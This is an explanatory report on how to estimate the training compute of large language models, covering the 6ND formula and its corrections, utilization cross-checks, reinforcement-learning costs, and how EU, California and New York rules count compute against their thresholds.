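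Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI brought the formula into use in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The formula has since become the standard approximation, often written as "6ND".

### Where the six comes from

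Training uses each parameter in three multiply-adds per token, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each multiply-add is 2 FLOP, so training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6ND FLOP in total for N parameters and D tokens. Training updates the parameters only once per batch, which adds almost no compute per token. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports batches of 16.8 million tokens for Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model. Even if each update took 20 operations per parameter, that would add about a millionth of an operation per parameter per token.

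The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that each parameter is used in one multiply-add per token in the forward pass and that the pass involves no other computation. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the emissions from training 5,227 open models. It put the real multiplier on parameters times tokens typically between 5 and 8, and used 6.

### Attention over long texts

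Attention compares each token with the tokens before it, and these comparisons use no parameters of their own. In each layer, the model compares the current token with an earlier one (2 FLOP for each unit of the model's width) and then adds in information from that earlier token (another 2). In a text of T tokens, a token has on average T/2 others before it. The forward pass therefore takes an extra 2 × layers × width × T operations per token, and training takes three times that:

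operations per token ≈ 6 × N + 6 × layers × width × T

On texts of T tokens, attention adds a fraction layers × width × T / N to the 6N estimate. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta did most of its pretraining on texts of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds 4%. On texts of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model supports, it would add 67%. Meta trained at that length only in a short later stage, so the effect on the total is small.

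Some developers count twice as many operations for attention. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so half of the square table of token pairs stays empty, but some software counts the whole table. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the model's speed per chip as 385 TFLOP/s when counting half the table and 432 when counting all of it. The chips did the same work, so the difference between the two speeds is the other half of the table. Each chip processed about 1,540 tokens per second, so half the table takes about 30 billion operations per token. That is 14% of 6N, for texts of only 4,096 tokens. At the same length, attention adds just 2% for Llama 3.1 405B. The share is larger for DeepSeek-V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token skips most of the parameters but not attention.

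The choice of T can cause much larger errors. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B, 31% more than 6ND gives for the same 15 trillion tokens. Its figures fit a count that includes the full square at each model's maximum text length. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, that length appears to be 131,072 tokens, and the listed total of 8.58 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 5.7 times what 6ND gives. Alibaba mostly pretrained the model on texts of 4,096 tokens, where even the full square would add only about 14%. An estimate that includes attention should therefore use the text length during training, which can be far shorter than the finished model's advertised limit.

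### Which parameters to count

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Training compute is therefore about 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but using total parameters would give 5.96 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times as much and more than Llama 3.1 405B took to train. The error grows as models become sparser. Trinity Large, an open model described in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of 31.

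If a developer publishes only the dimensions of a model, an outsider can calculate the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), attention takes 187 million parameters in each layer, and the dimensions listed there give 44 million for each expert. Every token goes through eight experts chosen by the router and one shared expert, which makes 396 million. The first three layers have a single dense block of the same size in place of experts. The calculation runs:

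- 61 layers × (187 + 396) million = 35.6 billion
- routers: 0.1 billion
- output matrix, which turns the last layer's result into a prediction: 0.9 billion
- embedding table, in which the model looks up each token's starting numbers: 0.9 billion

The sum is about 37.6 billion, which DeepSeek gives as 37 billion. N should exclude the embedding table, which involves no multiplication. The remaining 36.6 billion parameters take 220 billion operations per token, and attention raises the total to 250 billion. Zhao and colleagues also report 250 billion.

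Leaving out the embedding table lowers the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 by 2.5% and the one for Llama 3.1 405B by about 0.5%. The effect is larger in small models. A model with 1 billion parameters, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 262 million parameters in this table, about a quarter of the total. But some small models also use the table as their output matrix, in which case it takes part in the arithmetic and belongs in N. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them, so two papers can give different values of N for the same model.

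The next table converts published operation counts to operations per active parameter per training token. This factor would be 6 if 6ND were exact for a model.

| Model | Text length (tokens) | Operations per token (billions) | Factor in place of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,096 | 2,448 | 6.0 |
| Apertus 70B (full attention square) | 4,096 | 449 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 | 250 | 6.8 |
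| DeepSeek-V2 | 4,096 | 155 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (apparently full square) | 8,192 | 63 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 4,096 | 394 | 5.5 |

All six fall within Wang and colleagues' range of 5 to 8. Zhao and colleagues' figure for Qwen is hard to explain, because attention can only raise the factor and an embedding table would need more than 6 billion parameters to lower it that far. The figure may be wrong.

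### Which tokens to count

D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, which can differ from the size of the dataset. If a developer trains on the same text several times, every pass takes as much compute as the first, so Epoch AI multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of passes. For example, a model that makes four passes through 2 trillion tokens has a D of 8 trillion, and using the size of the dataset instead would make the estimate a quarter of what it should be.

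A corpus can also be larger than the data used for pretraining. DatologyAI prepared a corpus of 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, but the model was pretrained on 17 trillion. Using the larger number would make the compute estimate 18% too high. Rounding causes smaller errors. Meta's paper gives both "about 15T" and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey whose later versions include Llama 3.1, lists 15 trillion, which lowers the estimate by 4%.

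The formula also leaves out the compute used by a second model. Google trained its Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions of a larger "teacher", so the teacher must also run a forward pass over the training text. *Scaling with Collapse* puts Gemma 3 12B at 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its own and at 2.46 × 10²⁴ with the teacher's forward passes. Adding the teacher's training brings the total to 5.80 × 10²⁴. The two larger figures appear to be based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the teacher. Counting the teacher's training is debatable, since Google also released that model for others to use, but the forward passes are clearly part of training the smaller one.

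### Comparing the two methods on three open models

When a developer publishes parameters, tokens and chip-hours, an outsider can divide the operation count by the chip-time to estimate utilization. The table does this for three models, all trained on chips with the same dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The H800 used for DeepSeek's model is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links, and the GH200 used for Apertus combines a GPU of the H100's generation with a CPU.

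| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
| 6ND | 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Count with attention, without embeddings | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.70 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million | about 6 million |
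| Implied utilization from 6ND | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| Implied utilization from the fuller count | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The fuller count for Llama uses the attention formula above. The count for DeepSeek-V3 multiplies 250 billion operations per token by the number of tokens, and the count for Apertus comes from its developers.

For Llama, the fuller count removes most of the gap between the 6ND estimate and the estimate from chip-hours. Meta reported 38–43% utilization while the chips were training, and useful training took a little over 90% of the time. Dividing the fuller count's 36% utilization by 0.9 to exclude downtime gives 40%, in the middle of Meta's range. The estimate from chip-hours, with the same allowance for downtime, was 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within about 2% of the fuller count.

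DeepSeek-V3's 35% is also lower than the 38.94% of the BF16 peak that Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek measured, counting half the attention matrix. The gap comes entirely from the operations that 6ND leaves out, since the fuller count gives 39%. Downtime does not seem to play a part. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. This suggests that the company calculated the total from its normal training speed instead of adding up the hours the cluster was occupied, which may have been somewhat higher. The daily rate that Zhao and colleagues report, 272.8 billion tokens on 2,048 chips, gives almost the same total, 2.67 million chip-hours over 54 days.

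The total also covers only pretraining. DeepSeek lists another 119,000 chip-hours for training on longer texts and 5,000 for later stages, which together add under 5%. DeepSeek also trained an extra one-layer module to predict one token further ahead. Neither 6ND nor the count of 250 billion seems to include this module, which probably adds a few percent.

The 35% utilization for DeepSeek-V3 is measured against the H800's BF16 peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, for which the peak is twice as high, so the same speed is only 17% of the FP8 peak. An outsider who knew about the FP8 training and multiplied the FP8 peak by a typical 40% utilization would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the fuller count. Using the BF16 peak instead would give 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 3% of the fuller count, even though BF16 seems like the less accurate choice.

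Apertus comes out lowest, and its chip-hours are the least certain of the three. Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculated its training compute with a short program rather than 6ND. The program adds up the operations in every part of the model and counts the full attention square. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and texts of 4,096 tokens, attention adds 7.7% to 6ND, which explains nearly all of the difference between 6.30 and 6.74 × 10²⁴. Counting half the square would give about 6.5 × 10²⁴ and an implied utilization of 30%.

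The team says the figure of 6 million GPU-hours is an underestimate because it excludes loading the model, failures, downtime and early performance problems. The measured speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU supports this, since 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours even without interruptions. The team estimates that repeating the run with a working setup and normal overheads would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That would imply 21% utilization.

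Apertus's lower speed is partly due to the number of chips. The team kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens and compared 4,096 GPUs with 32, the smallest number with enough memory. Each GPU in the large system ran at 80% of its speed in the small one. That implies a speed of about 900 tokens per second per GPU in the small system, or 41% of peak, which is close to Meta's figures for Llama.

The survey of language models lists enough data to repeat the check on two older models. Meta's Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens in 1.7 million A100-hours, which implies 44% utilization. StarCoder, a programming model with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens with 512 A100s for 624 hours, which implies 26%.

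### Choosing a method

Counting operations doesn't require guessing the utilization, so it is the better method when the developer has published N and D. The formula itself is usually off by less than 15% for a large model trained on texts of a few thousand tokens, and including attention's operations in the count can correct most of that error.

The count also does not depend on hardware, software or number format. Hernández-Cano and colleagues switched their smaller model, Apertus 8B, to FP8 partway through its training. Throughput rose by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU, while operations per token stayed the same. (They went back to the old format after 300 billion tokens because the model's prediction error had risen.) An outsider could therefore estimate the training compute from parameters and tokens without knowing about the switch, whereas an estimate from chip-hours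 would have to account for it.

The chip-time method works better when the developer keeps N or D secret, as most leading companies now do, because guessing a closed model's size can introduce a larger error than guessing the chips' utilization. Epoch AI also recommends it for designs whose operations are too complicated to count. The method suits training in which many tokens do not get the full six operations per parameter. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model spends part of the time generating rollouts, which uses only forward passes.

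With both sets of data, the implied utilization is a good test for mistakes. A result between about 15% and 50% is plausible for a large run on recent chips. Mistakenly using DeepSeek-V3's total parameters instead of its active parameters would give about 630% of the BF16 peak, which is impossible. Smaller mistakes can go unnoticed. For example, doubling Apertus's tokens would give 59%, which is high but not absurd.

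### Measuring operations directly

Anyone with a model's code can also use software to count the operations. Some tools calculate the number from the sizes of the matrices the model multiplies. Others, called profilers, record what the chip does while the program runs. Every training step takes nearly the same number of operations, so a developer can measure one step and multiply by the number of steps.

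Such tools have not always been reliable. In a test published by Epoch AI, Hobbhahn tried several of them on 13 image-recognition networks, using an NVIDIA P100, a chip from 2016. The simple counters agreed with each other on the forward pass but could not count the backward pass. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems covered both, but it missed some operations and counted others more than once, in one case 16 times. Its total for a batch of 64 images should have been 64 times its total for a single image, but it sometimes was not. Two networks appeared to use less than 4% of the chip's peak, which Hobbhahn attributes to faulty counting.

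Three of the counters treated a multiply-add as one operation, while the profilers treated it as two, so their results differed by a factor of two before correction. After Hobbhahn removed the double counting, the backward pass took about twice as many operations as the forward pass, as the derivation of 6ND predicts.

Those tests are old, and PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has since added a counter that covers the backward pass. It is still safest to count one forward pass, check whether the tool counts a multiply-add as one operation or two, and multiply by three. This method also leaves out recomputed activations, which a profiler would include if it measured real training steps.

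Counting by hand, layer by layer, can go wrong as well. In a worked example, Epoch AI calculates 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the original Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models build on. The calculation gives each attention head an input width of 64, but in the published design every head takes the full width of 1,024. Correcting this raises the total by a third, to 9.3 × 10¹⁸. The larger version of the model has 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens by Epoch AI's figures, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. This is close enough to the corrected count that checking the original total against it would have revealed the error.

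## Counting reinforcement learning and other work beyond pretraining

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so estimates of training compute could leave those stages out. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training for some models. The 6ND formula does not fit reinforcement learning, because the model generates text for much of this stage and is trained on that text only afterwards.

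### The cost of a rollout token

Each step of reinforcement learning starts with a batch of problems, often with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks. The model generates several rollouts for each problem, and each rollout gets a score. The developer then trains the model to make the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. The next step starts with the updated model.

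Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive the cost of this process for small language models that they trained to solve chess puzzles. For a model with N parameters, each rollout token takes:

- 2N FLOP to generate, since writing a token is one forward pass
- 6N FLOP to learn from, as in pretraining
- 2N FLOP more if the developer uses a reference model

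The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, and the developer penalises the new model for drifting too far from it. The total is therefore 10N per rollout token with a reference model and 8N without one:

reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 8 to 10 × N × rollout tokens

Rollout tokens include the problem as well as the answer, and every answer counts separately. Shen and colleagues gave the model 256 problems per step and had it write eight answers to each, with a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. One step could involve up to 6.3 million answer tokens. For their largest model, which has 1.03 billion parameters, that many tokens take about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

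For a mixture-of-experts model, N is again the number of active parameters. Training on the same rollouts a second time adds another 6N FLOP per token, and using a language model to score the answers adds 2 FLOP per token for each of the scoring model's active parameters.

### Discarded rollouts and slow generation

Developers don't always learn from every rollout. Shen and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that compares each answer's score with the average score for the same problem. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A developer can drop such a group before the learning pass, so each of its tokens takes only 2N FLOP.

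Generation takes few operations but a lot of time. Memory bandwidth limits its speed, and chips that have finished their answers may wait for the longest one in the batch. In coding tasks, they may also wait for a program to run. Ciarfaglia and colleagues name token-by-token generation, frequent synchronisation, evaluations and small batches as reasons EngGPT2's utilization stayed below 10% in the stage after mid-training. That stage took 1.6% of the model's chip-hours but only 0.6% of its FLOP.

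The model from the start of this reference has 100 billion parameters. Pretraining it on 10 trillion tokens of text took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.2 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. Suppose it now learns from 500 billion rollout tokens without a reference model. The table assumes 40% utilization for learning and 5% for generation, and compares a developer who keeps every rollout with one who discards half.

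| | Every rollout kept | Half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 500 billion | 1 trillion |
| FLOP for generation | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| FLOP for learning | 3.0 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| Total FLOP | 4.0 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| H100-hours for generation | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |
| H100-hours for learning | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| Total H100-hours | 770,000 | 1,330,000 |
| FLOP relative to pretraining | 7% | 8% |
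| Chip-hours relative to pretraining | 18% | 32% |

Discarding half the rollouts raises the FLOP by 25% and the chip-hours by 73%. An outsider who knew only the 1.33 million chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization throughout would estimate 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the actual figure.

Specialists are unsure what utilization to assume for reinforcement learning. In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The example's average utilization is 15% if every rollout is kept and 11% if half are discarded. Both figures are within the main text's range and above the appendix's.

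### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

Epoch AI's range for early 2025 is 1–10% of pretraining compute, but individual models fall well outside it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collects the public evidence on reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning generated about 460 million tokens during reinforcement learning, which used less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Both models had first trained on worked solutions written by other companies' reasoning models, so they had less left to learn and are a poor guide to frontier models.

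The highest estimate in that collection, for DeepSeek-R1, is probably several times too high. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning, which started from DeepSeek-V3, generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of pretraining. The formula gives the same result, but the token count was a guess: 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³. DeepSeek's R1 paper, in the version *Nature* published in September 2025, reports that R1 and its experimental predecessor R1-Zero together took about 147,000 H800-hours. Even at the full BF16 peak, those hours would yield only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At 15% utilization, they yield about 8 × 10²², or 2% of pretraining.

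Compute for reinforcement learning grew quickly from this low base. At the launch of its reasoning model o3, OpenAI showed a chart indicating that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI argues that the chart almost certainly covers only reinforcement learning, because its earliest version of o1 had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about a quarter of the problems in a hard mathematics contest, which a model with so little total compute could not have done. xAI reported another tenfold increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Two such increases take a training stage from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%, so the pace could not last. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and then to grow only as fast as total compute, roughly fourfold a year.

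At least one company has since passed that point. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, started from an existing pretrained model and scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold for a new version. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of the total compute. If the other 15% went to training the underlying open model, Cursor's own training used 5.7 times as much. Some of that may have been further pretraining, so the share of reinforcement learning alone is unknown.

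A specialised programming model may need an unusual amount of reinforcement learning, but the chess experiments suggest that the best share for reinforcement learning generally grows with the compute budget. Shen and colleagues looked for the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With little compute, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, because reinforcement learning gains little from a weak starting model. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These results apply when the model gets one attempt at each puzzle; with 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

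These shares also do not measure how much a model learned. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that there is little public data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

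Epoch AI's explanation starts from the low cost of reinforcement learning at the time. If post-training is 1% of the total, a developer can triple it and barely change the budget, and Epoch AI judges that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. It roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched, using the new methods, by one with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

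OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but according to Epoch AI it did not, mainly because it was short of time and chips. Larger models take longer to generate rollouts, every change to the method needs experiments, and good training problems take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

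All of this is inference by outsiders. The estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. The general argument is stronger than the numbers because it depends only on post-training having been effective and having taken little compute. It also implies that the drop was temporary, because once post-training is a large part of the budget, tripling it takes a lot of compute too. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

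The comparison covers only the final training run of each model. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

### What counts toward the total

Choosing what to count can change a total more than any error in utilization. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model also used a larger, 400-billion-parameter model to generate 2 trillion tokens of practice text, and kept the better half for training. Generating that text took 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens.

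| Work included | Added FLOP | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning, rollouts kept | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Discarded rollouts | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Synthetic text, including the discarded half | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the larger model | 36 × 10²⁴ | 44 × 10²⁴ |

It is not obvious whether an estimate for the smaller model should include the larger model's training. The smaller model would have been worse without it, but the developer may have trained the larger model to serve customers too, in which case the same work would be counted for both models. Epoch AI raises this question in its article on GPT-5 but does not answer it.

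Failed runs and experiments can also use more compute than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If FLOP were proportional to spending, developing a model whose final run took 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take between 3 and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The true figure is probably lower, since experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The MiniMax share is the least certain, because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million.

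### How the EU AI Act counts

Which compute is counted affects which companies have legal duties. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it among the models with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, and one of the Act's recitals lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of that total.

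In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission wants providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex lists examples.

| Kind of compute | Counts toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly contributes to parameter updates | Yes |
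| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training any weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
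| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

Rollouts are private synthetic data, so the 2N for generating them should count even if the developer discards them. The annex does not mention reference models, but the general rule seems to cover them, so it is safer to count the full 8N to 10N. For the example model, the Commission's rules give 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Including the larger model's training would bring the total to more than four times the threshold. Because the rules exclude parent models, a developer can pass on much of a large model's ability to a small one that stays below the threshold.

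Providers may choose their own method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and they document their assumptions. For the example model, a 30% margin gives a range of 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the true figure could be over the threshold. The Commission describes a hardware-based method, which is the chip-time formula, and an architecture-based method, which counts the operations in the forward and backward passes and allows 6ND as a shortcut for some large dense language models. Operations count equally in every number format.

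The annex does not define utilization, but the right figure is MFU, because recomputed activations do not count. Its two hardware-based examples assume 50%, which is higher than most developers report. One example is an image model that used 200,000 A100-hours, which works out to about 10²³ FLOP. At 35% utilization, the same hours would give 7.6 × 10²² FLOP.

A footnote also appears to misstate when the 6ND shortcut applies. It allows the shortcut if a model has far more parameters than T/12, where T is the number of tokens in its context. Every language model meets that condition, since T/12 is only about 11,000 even for a context of 131,072 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' paper, which the Commission cites, instead compares T/12 with the model's width. In a standard dense model, attention adds a fraction of about T / (12 × width) to the 6ND estimate, so attention is negligible only if the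 width is much larger than T/12.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold, at 10²³ FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models. The Commission first proposed 10²² and raised it after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold is only indicative, and a model must also be able to generate certain kinds of output, such as text. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the compute used to generate synthetic data may not count.

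According to Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor's Composer 1.5 would exceed that threshold, since its post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Amendments that entered into force in July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the obligations for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

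The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that tens of models would probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite calls from experts and EU governments.

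### EngGPT2 as a compliance case

Engineering Group published the calculation it used to classify EngGPT2. Ciarfaglia and colleagues applied the chip-time formula to each stage, with the utilization they had measured:

| Stage | A100-hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
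| Post-training | 4,000 | about 8% on average | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

The total is about 1/175 of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the team concludes that the duties for systemic risk do not apply, and no plausible error would change this. Counting operations gives a similar result of 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, using 6ND with about 3.2 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens. This is 15% lower, which is within the Commission's margin, and the arithmetic of attention probably explains part of the difference.

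The calculation closely follows the Commission's hardware-based method. It uses the dense peak and treats each stage separately, as the annex recommends when the number of chips changes. It may overcount slightly because the post-training hours include evaluations, which the Commission excludes. It does not separately count private synthetic data, but the team would have had to use more than 170 times the model's entire training compute on such data to reach the threshold.

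Ciarfaglia and colleagues also classify EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model, but this conclusion is less certain because 5.7 × 10²² FLOP is below the indicative threshold of 10²³. A provider can accept the basic duties for such models as a precaution, and Engineering Group presents compliance with the Act as one of the project's aims.

### The rules in California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to foundation models (broadly capable models that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would exceed the threshold if reinforcement learning added more than 4 × 10²⁵. Unlike the Commission's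 annex, the statute gives no counting method or margin of error, and it does not specify whether to include compute used to generate synthetic data or train a parent model.

New York has moved to the same definition. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a compute cost of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The two thresholds were close. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 per hour. They would have diverged as the price per operation fell, because a developer could then pass 10²⁶ FLOP for less than $100 million.

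Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law in many respects, with a few important differences. Compute still determines which models the law covers, but no longer which companies have the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the amendment defines a "large frontier developer" by revenue instead of compute. California also uses revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year.

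## The clusters that trained recent frontier models

Leading developers keep the size of their models secret, but some disclose how many chips a training run used. OpenAI did not do so for GPT-4. Its president, Greg Brockman, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that training finished around August 2022. The usual figure for that run, about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, comes from a 2023 SemiAnalysis report. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s in one of two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs. It later emptied five working data centres to put 129,000 H100s into a single system, according to Exame (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus, its Memphis site, which started with 100,000 H100s. By the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI said Colossus had 200,000 GPUs.

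### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the training run as its largest so far and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Stratechery that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but he would not discuss the model's architecture.

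In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the run used "~100K+" Grace Blackwell chips in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. These could be GB200s or GB300s. GB200s seem more likely, since OpenAI had trained the earlier GPT-5.5 on them at the same site, in Abilene, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. The difference hardly affects an estimate of compute, because the two chips have the same peak speed in BF16 and in FP8.

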